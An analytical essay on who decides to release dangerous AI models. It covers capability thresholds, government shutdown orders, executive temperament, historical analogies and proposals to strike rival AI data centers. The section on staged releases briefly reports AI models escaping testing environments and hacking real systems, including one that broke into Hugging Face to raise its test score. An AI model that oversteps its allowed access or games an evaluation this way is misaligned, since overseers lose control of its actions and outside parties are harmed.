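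Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. No test measures either ability directly. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A bold executive and a cautious one could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether the model has crossed a threshold, and so about whether they have a decision to make.

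Releasing a model that has crossed a threshold isn't necessarily reckless, because if the filters work, the public gets a model that refuses dangerous requests. The comparison with war fits best when executives know the model is dangerous and doubt the safeguards, but would gain a great deal by releasing it.

### Who signs off

| Developer | Who decides | Who else has a formal role | If a rival releases first |
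|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a separate trust review the decision | May go ahead, but the board and the trust must approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | A safety group makes recommendations and a board committee oversees | May relax its requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Safety staff prepare the case for release | Its own safeguards may depend on what other developers adopt |

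The entry for Anthropic describes version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, and one of the revisions let the trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The entry for Google DeepMind describes the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The safety group can recommend more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the basis of its approach. That August, the company found that a forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. It responded with new safety practices,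 according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced that with narrower promises, and Anthropic now commits to delaying a very capable model mainly when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards of their own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards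 stronger than the rival's.

These clauses make sense in a single case. If criminals can already use one company's model to break into banks, a second, equally capable model adds little danger. But the clauses make the outcome depend on the company most willing to take the risk. Suppose that five developers each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model and decide independently. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and the others then have an excuse to follow. The first release therefore matters most, and the executive who approves it can't use a rival's model as an excuse.

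### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws that nobody had fixed, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

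People with the authority to release Mythos decided to do so at a known time. They recognized the danger and could have kept the model to themselves. But the decision was easy to reverse, because customers used Mythos over the internet and never held its weights, so Anthropic could end anyone's access within minutes. By limiting the release, Anthropic reduced a large risk to a much smaller one that a cautious executive might also have accepted.

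Some danger remained, because a spy or a careless employee at any of those organizations might have misused the model. Anthropic was also relying on the flaws being repaired before rivals could build a similar model. Keeping Mythos entirely private was also risky, because the flaws would have stayed open until somebody else found them. As with Truman and the atomic bomb, it isn't obvious which option a cautious person would have chosen.

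### What governments can stop

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented. The models were unavailable for 20 days, and the government then restricted OpenAI's models too, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

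The US government can therefore stop a release without a new law from Congress. It used export controls, which normally cover the sale of goods and technology abroad. Rozenshtein thought this legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not make the order public. Without it, outsiders cannot tell who made the decision or how dangerous that person believed the models were.

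By late 2026 no federal law required developers to get permission before a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to wait for approval. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* describes an arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers released them to trusted partners, and some oversight over who those partners were. This access could help officials decide whether to intervene.

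American releases therefore go ahead unless the government objects. A president who wants to stop one has to confront a powerful company, perhaps on uncertain legal grounds, so a bold president might be more likely to intervene than a timid one. The findings on war would suggest the opposite. Inside the company, the model stays private unless an executive decides to release it, so the findings on war fit an executive's choice better than a president's.

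Proposals from two of the companies differ over whether to change this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that a federal center evaluate the most capable models before release. This would give officials better information, but the center couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules that could block the training or release of models that cross thresholds without better safeguards, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such rules could make the government's approval necessary.

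Another option would deal with competition more directly. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points to a section of the Defense Production Act that lets a president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defense. AI developers could agree not to release models with certain capabilities, and the act would give them a defense against antitrust lawsuits. The attorney general would first have to find that no alternative less harmful to competition would work. The act also lets the president survey companies about their capabilities, which could include models they use only internally.

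China has required approval in practice since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can therefore keep a chatbot off the market. But its tests deal mostly with political content and other forbidden speech, and the rules exempt models that companies don't offer to the public in China. A model that is good at writing malware might do well in these tests if it avoids forbidden political topics. Xi Jinping could presumably stop any release, even one the rules don't cover, if someone told him about the danger.

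### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted it. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he also said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. The company had also limited its employees' use of one such model while it strengthened its monitoring.

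The pause in releases is close to what a capability threshold should produce, since Anthropic compared its safeguards with what the models could do and held the models back. The training delay is more unusual, because Anthropic decided on it before there was a model to test. Both decisions are easy to reverse, so they commit the company to much less than a release would.

It is hard to say how much the training delay mattered. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's announcement a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares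 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway, a possibility outsiders can't easily rule out.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, rejected stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Another LessWrong commenter defended this position with a rough calculation: if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when your own company moves quickly, and only 60 percent when a competitor does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is correct, but every chief executive can use it, and if the heads of five companies each believe that their own is the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

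### Doubts among the staff

Many people who build these models worry about where the competition is heading. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

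Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. It is hard to know how common these views are, because the people who talk to reporters may be the most worried.

If the reports are right, bad news can reach the leaders of these companies, at least some of the time. In personalist regimes, officials may hide such news because they fear the ruler. An AI researcher who objects may lose a job but can usually find another. A mass resignation would hurt the company, so the staff can punish an executive, as voters or party officials can punish a ruler. But many employees own shares and become richer when a release succeeds, so they may have mixed feelings about using that power.

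### Are chief executives like rulers?

Findings about temperament could in principle apply to executives, since they concern people rather than political institutions. But hardly any AI executives have taken part in a rebellion, one of the experiences studied in world leaders, so those data offer little help. Research on business leaders is a better source.

In a 2008 study of 394 large American firms from 1980 to 1994, the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate examined whether overconfident chief executives buy more companies. They measured overconfidence by how executives handled their stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Executives already have much of their wealth and their careers tied to one company, so a sensible one should usually cash in options once the share price has risen well above the fixed price. Malmendier and Tate counted executives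 as overconfident if they had kept an option until its last year even though the shares were already worth at least 40 percent more than the fixed price.

The odds of making an acquisition were 65 percent higher for overconfident executives. For a firm with a 10 percent chance of making one in a given year, that would raise the chance to about 15 percent. When an overconfident executive announced an acquisition, the buyer's share price fell by 0.9 percent on average, compared with 0.12 percent for other executives. On average, the overconfident executives gained nothing by holding on to their options, which suggests they weren't keeping them because they knew good news was coming.

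Overconfidence differs from risk appetite. In the earlier worked example, a bold leader knows the danger and accepts it for a small premium, whereas an overconfident leader underestimates the danger or overestimates the gain. The two are hard to separate in practice, because someone who enjoys risk might also hold on to options.

Overconfidence may help executives succeed in technology. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found in 2012 that American firms with overconfident chief executives invested more in research between 1993 and 2003. These firms also obtained more patents and produced more innovation from a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. AI companies may therefore attract and reward people who tend to underestimate danger.

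Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau reported in 2017 that chief executives who had lived through moderately deadly natural disasters as children ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had lived through extremely deadly ones were more cautious. Similarly, in the data on world leaders, leaders who had been soldiers but never saw combat were more inclined to go to war. People who have been near danger without seeing its worst effects may conclude that danger is manageable.

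All these studies measure how executives treat their investors' money. A bad acquisition mostly hurts shareholders, while a bad release might hurt millions of people who never agreed to the risk. An executive could easily be bold about one and careful about the other. The research makes it likely that the choice of chief executive matters, but it can't predict who would release a dangerous model.

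Research on companies also provides a rough counterpart to the findings on personalist rule. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira studied large American firms in the 1990s and measured a chief executive's power by, for example, whether that person had founded the firm or was the only insider on its board. Firms with more powerful executives had more variable share returns, with both better and worse results. One would expect this if fewer people can correct a powerful executive.

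Mark Zuckerberg is probably the clearest example in AI of a leader who is hard to remove. He holds a majority of the votes at Meta through special shares, so the other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman and did so in 2023, but he returned within days. Even so, a founder is far less free than a dictator, because courts can fine the company, customers can leave, and the founder can't imprison an engineer who brings bad news.

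The comparison with dictators is also imperfect because the audiences may want different things. Voters and party officials punish rulers for losing wars, which usually makes those rulers more careful. Shareholders may punish an executive for being slow, because a delayed model loses sales. A founder whom nobody can dismiss might therefore find it easier than a hired executive to hold back a dangerous model. But investors do not always object to caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only 11 days earlier, rose on the news of its training delay.

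### Russia's approval of Sputnik V

Governments have sometimes released other products before knowing whether the products were safe. On August 11, 2020, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had approved Sputnik V, the world's first registered COVID-19 vaccine. Its developers had tested it on 76 people and had not begun the large trial they were planning. An association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia had asked the health ministry to wait for that trial, so officials knew about the risk.

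The vaccine turned out to work well. In interim results published in *The Lancet* in February 2021, 16 of about 15,000 vaccinated people had caught COVID-19, compared with 62 of about 4,900 given a placebo, an efficacy of 91.6 percent. Some outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. The result cannot show that approving the vaccine in August 2020 was sensible, because nobody knew the result then. Waiting was dangerous too, because thousands of people worldwide were dying of the disease every day.

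Donald Trump also wanted a vaccine quickly, preferably before the presidential election that November. But in October, despite White House resistance, the US Food and Drug Administration published a standard that made this practically impossible, because it required companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. The agency didn't approve the first vaccine for emergency use until December 11. Trump and Putin seem to have wanted much the same thing, but only Putin was able to get it. One pair of countries proves little, but this contrast is what we would expect from the regime-level findings.

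An American president who wanted a dangerous AI model released would face weaker institutions than Trump did in 2020. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a vaccine off the market until it has seen the evidence. No American agency has the same power over AI models, and OpenAI's proposal would not create one.

### Release by degrees

Developers usually release a model in stages, first to employees, then to selected customers, and finally to the public, so it is less clear that anyone makes a single decision. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now release some models to chosen partners first. At each stage the company learns more and can still withdraw the model. On this view, a release is another form of incremental development, and an executive's temperament should matter little.

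This is often true, but it assumes that the early stages are safe. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop. One of OpenAI's models, which no customer was using at the time, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. For systems like this, the important decision may come when a company first lets its own staff use the model widely. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal use, which puts a yes-or-no decision at that earlier point. A company also can't publish a model's weights gradually.

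Small steps can also change what people consider acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings failed to seal it.

Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after a shuttle flight in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so this was a warning. But they analyzed the damage, concluded that the safety margin was large enough and let the shuttle fly again. Damage appeared on later flights, the shuttles came back safely, and each time the engineers accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

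On the evening before the Challenger launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and reversed the recommendation. The charts shown that evening left out most of the flights without damage, which made the evidence look weaker than it was. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later counted damage to the O-rings, which sealed the booster joints, on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

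Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the safety rules, whose practical meaning had changed over the years. She had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. The commission put more weight on pressure from NASA and on poor communication. Both accounts make the temperament of the top officials seem less important. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument with Thiokol, so they could not have knowingly accepted that danger.

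Capability thresholds ought to protect AI developers from this kind of drift, because a company sets them before it has a finished model to sell, but companies also revise them. In 2026 Anthropic clarified its definition of the AI research threshold in April and changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May, saying it wanted to track the danger more closely. The changes may well be right, since early thresholds were partly guesses, but the engineers who kept accepting damaged O-rings also had a technical reason each time.

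## Striking a rival's data centers

A capability threshold restrains only the company that adopts it. A government that fears a model under development abroad can't control its release, but it could try to destroy the data centers used to train it. No state is known to have bombed another's data centers to slow its AI development, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

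In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. The cases begin with Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War and include the American bombing of Iraq in 1991.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also counted cases in which leaders considered an attack but decided against it, because attacks are rare and mostly happened during ongoing wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they found only two peacetime attacks since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. A dataset of attacks alone would also not distinguish a leader who called off an attack at the last minute from one who never considered it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive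 War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes one such cancellation. Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India dropped it just before the raid.

Leaders' refusals to attack are hard to count, though, because historians learn about them from archives and memoirs. Democracies tend to open their archives sooner, and a dictator who discussed an attack with two generals may leave no record of it. Considering an attack is also a different decision from ordering one, and only the order resembles a decision to go to war.

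A state was more likely to attack a nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that another team obtained the same figures from the original data. If the model is logistic, as is common for yes-or-no outcomes, past violence multiplies the odds by about 17. The plausible range runs from 2 to more than 120, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure.

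Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that fear of international condemnation did not seem to either. But Indian officials worried about condemnation when they gave up the raid on Kahuta. George W. Bush turned down Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor, and wrote that bombing it would be easy militarily but would cause "severe blowback." Such worries may decide a few close cases, too few to show up in the statistics, or leaders who were unwilling for other reasons may mention them afterward.

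A bigger limitation for AI is that none of the targets in the dataset had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. According to a Rising Powers Initiative summary of cross-national research, a state's risk of being attacked grows as it gets closer to a bomb and falls dramatically once it has one. Governments have considered raids on nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did against China in 1969, but they have rarely gone ahead. They do sometimes attack such states in other ways, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it used drones to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

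### The attacker's own regime

In these findings, autocracy refers to the target's government. Fuhrmann and Kreps explain that governments worry more about a bomb in the hands of a leader who answers to nobody. They think such worries tend to be overblown. None of the three predictors describes the attacker's government, so their main results can't show whether personalist rulers attack nuclear programs more often than other leaders do. One might expect them to, since Weeks found that they start more disputes.

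Fuhrmann's history of the cases allows a rough check, and unrestrained rulers appear in it without dominating it. Britain, the United States, Israel, Iran and Iraq carried out attacks, and the first three were democracies. Saddam Hussein, a personalist ruler, bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times during the Iran–Iraq War and fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona plant in 1991. Muammar Gaddafi wanted to raid Dimona in 1981 but could not persuade Iraq or the Soviet Union to help.

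This doesn't refute the finding about disputes, because an attack on a nuclear plant takes long-range aircraft or missiles and good intelligence, and many of the states that had both were democracies. A fair test would compare personalist rulers with other leaders who had similar air forces and enemies, but there are probably too few cases. So far, there is almost no evidence on which types of regime carry out preventive attacks.

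### Kennedy, Johnson and China's bomb

The evidence on individual leaders is better. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) used archives to compare how American presidents and Israeli prime ministers responded to other countries' nuclear programs. She concludes that a leader's beliefs explain the decision to use preventive force better than institutions or the distribution of power do.

Her comparison of John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson comes close to a natural experiment. In the early 1960s American officials expected China to test a nuclear bomb soon. Kennedy seriously considered stopping it, and the options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. After Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, Johnson governed under the same constitution, with the same Congress and most of the same senior advisers, and faced the same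 Chinese program. He decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

In Whitlark's account, two beliefs matter: what a president thinks will happen as nuclear weapons spread, and whether he thinks the United States could deter the particular country once it had them. Kennedy had worried for years about accidents and about other countries copying each new nuclear power, and he doubted that anyone could deter Mao Zedong. Johnson had thought less about the subject and believed more in deterrence. A president who is optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons may still consider an attack if the country seems aggressive and hard to deter, but Johnson did not find China threatening enough to justify one.

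A regime-level finding would predict the same behavior from Kennedy and Johnson, since voters and Congress could punish either of them. Something else must explain the difference between them, and their beliefs are a good candidate. But these are beliefs about danger, which differ from risk appetite. The two men may have been equally willing to take risks but disagreed about what would happen if they did nothing.

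In *Article Review 91*, Volpe (2018) reviews the article in which Whitlark first made this argument and finds the evidence on Kennedy compelling but the evidence on Johnson less so. Whitlark counts a leader as considering force only if that leader involves the national security agencies and asks for studies of whether an attack would work. Johnson hardly needed to ask, because the studies Kennedy had ordered reached him soon after he took office. Johnson may also have looked at them and decided it was too late. After the Chinese test, a committee Johnson appointed did examine military options, but Whitlark leaves it out because its members came from outside the government.

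Volpe also doubts that optimism about nuclear weapons can explain why attacks are so rare, because few American officials have been optimists. Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz were strong pessimists, yet George H. W. Bush's administration, in which they served, declined to consider force against North Korea because even discussing it might have spoiled diplomacy.

Kennedy was more willing than Johnson to explore an attack on China, but neither ordered one, and it is unclear whether Kennedy would have. Bush and Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, did act differently over the Syrian reactor. Olmert asked Bush to bomb it, and when Bush declined, Olmert had Israeli aircraft do it. But Israel borders Syria and had fought several wars against it, so this comparison is weaker evidence of a difference between the leaders themselves than the comparison of Kennedy and Johnson.

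### The attacks on Iran in 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defenses and military commanders. Nine days later, American bombers and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, in part because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. This had partly changed by 2025, since Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in April and October 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps's other reason was that an attack might not work, because Iran had spread its program over many sites, possibly including secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild. That worry was justified too. American officials disagreed about whether the bombing had set Iran's program back by months or years, and international inspectors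 could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

The attacks are weaker evidence for the importance of leaders than they first appear. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden had all declined to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, and Donald Trump did it, but he had not done it during his first term, from 2017 to 2021. Benjamin Netanyahu's willingness to attack seems to have been necessary, but for years it was not enough. He had favored an attack for well over a decade, during most of which he was prime minister, and around 2010 his own security chiefs and some of his ministers resisted. The biggest change by 2025 was that an attack had become less risky. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defense and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to retaliate.

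Trump's own beliefs may also have mattered. In March 2025 his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that the intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In June Trump said she was wrong. He could act on his own estimate against that of his agencies, without a vote in Congress, so he was about as free in this decision as Kennedy would have been.

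### When a state might attack an AI program

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could create similar pressure. The revised version of their study for RAND, a research organization, lists four variables, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well the possible ways of preventing it would work, what those would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

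A simple inequality, which is not theirs, shows how these fit together. A government that compares averages attacks if

q × s × L > C.

Here q is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a dangerous lead, L is the harm this lead would cause, s is the share of the danger an attack removes, and C is the expected losses from attacking, including those from retaliation. A leader who expects war sooner or later will expect smaller additional losses from starting it now, so C is lower.

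Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 20. A leader who puts q at 0.8 expects an attack to prevent harm worth 40, which is more than C, and orders it. A leader who puts q at 0.1 expects it to prevent harm worth only 5 and refuses. The two may have the same attitude to risk. If the rival has hidden or copied enough of its program to lower s to 0.2, even the first leader expects to prevent harm worth only 16, which is less than C, and does not attack.

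This inequality doesn't include a leader's appetite for risk. It's hard to say whether a greater appetite for risk would favor attacking, because doing nothing is also a gamble, as it was for Truman in 1945. After the attack on Osirak, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that standing by would have let Saddam Hussein build several bombs and led to another Holocaust. To someone who believes that, attacking is the cautious choice. The finding about risk-prone leaders therefore applies less clearly to preventive attacks than to invasions for territory.

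Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. The revised study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the original's most surprising conclusion, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

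There are good reasons to expect the leading country to be the more likely attacker. A country that already has AGI knows that it works, while a country that is behind has to act on a forecast. The leading country may also have gained better weapons and defenses from AGI, which would raise s and lower C. The weaker country would be attacking an opponent that was already pulling ahead. As long as American developers lead, this argument implies that the United States is more likely to attack than China, although people who discuss preventive attack often imagine China striking the United States in desperation.

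Everything in the inequality except the result of an actual attack is someone's estimate. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A leader who fears that a rival will soon be able to use AI to destroy their own country's nuclear forces might attack even if no AI could ever do that.

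In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI probably could never enable a country to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, without being able to rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect them from networks. If Fearon is right, L is smaller than many people think, because even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. C is also very large for anyone who bombs such a rival. But Mueller's point still applies, because peace is preserved this way only if presidents and general secretaries accept Fearon's argument.

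Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. Governments can protect, hide and duplicate their AI facilities, which lowers s. They can threaten retaliation, which raises C. Or they can reassure a rival by being open about their work or sharing the technology, which lowers q or L. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes up the first approach again and recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI. This approach has the advantage of working against both bold and cautious rivals.

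Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programs with Fuhrmann, expects the greatest danger during a long period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how far the other has got. She thinks faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, in effect argues against speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. Import AI points out that if leaders are most likely to attack when they believe AI is powerful, experts who convince them of its power may make an attack more likely.

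### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In 2025 they proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, modeled on mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons. If one country aggressively seeks dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling training runs and, if nothing else works, bomb data centers. Knowing this should deter every country from trying. The three think this already describes the current situation, and they also recommend it.

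Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

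Other critics have examined the proposal's assumptions. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds it plausible that China could follow American progress closely, since American developers probably can't keep their technical work secret from Chinese spies. But it also notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders don't believe in the danger, they have no reason to sabotage anything, and the deterrent fails. A commenter in the online discussion *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* praised the proposal's candor about attacks on data centers but complained that it presents what its writers want to happen as inevitable.

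Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to study the competition between the United States and China. In his model, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, and preemptive strikes make the situation less stable. Treating each country as a single player is reasonable for many purposes, but it leaves out the person who would have to order a strike.

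A threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed country works only if the rival believes that a particular president or general secretary would carry it out. A leader known for caution would weaken the threat, while a reckless one would make it believable but would also be more likely to act on a false alarm. Mutual assured destruction has the same difficulty, but it requires a leader to retaliate after an attack has destroyed cities, whereas this threat requires a leader to start the fighting over an AI system that may not work.

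*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, brought the idea closer to official planning. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, describes four possible phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, or both have it. He thinks the US government should consider extreme measures if China is about to reach AGI first or already has it, including espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run the system. Officials would have to work out which buildings to hit, with what weapons, and how likely a general war would be.

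Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, emphasized the strikes most, as did other journalists. The summary of the report they covered recommends something more limited, an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. This is one of nine recommendations, and another is to set up diplomatic channels with China about AI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centers because of how China might use them one day.

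The report also contains reasons for a leader to refuse. Stokes doubts that China's AI community is as focused on AGI as Silicon Valley is, and he argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. These points lower q and L in the inequality, but a president who read only the headlines might put both much higher.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

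States have already attacked data centers, though probably not for this purpose. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region went offline and that banks, payment services and delivery apps stopped working.

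It's unclear who in Iran chose these targets, and the press reports name nobody. The war's opening attack had killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader and commander of the armed forces, the day before. Iran's constitution gives his duties to a council of three until clerics choose a successor. Khamenei might have approved a list of targets before he died, or the surviving commanders might have picked them. A local unit could also have acted by itself, since the Revolutionary Guards had reorganized in the 2000s so that their provincial commands could keep fighting without orders from Tehran. If Khamenei approved the list, one man made the decision in advance, but if a local unit chose the targets, no national leader's temperament explains the choice.

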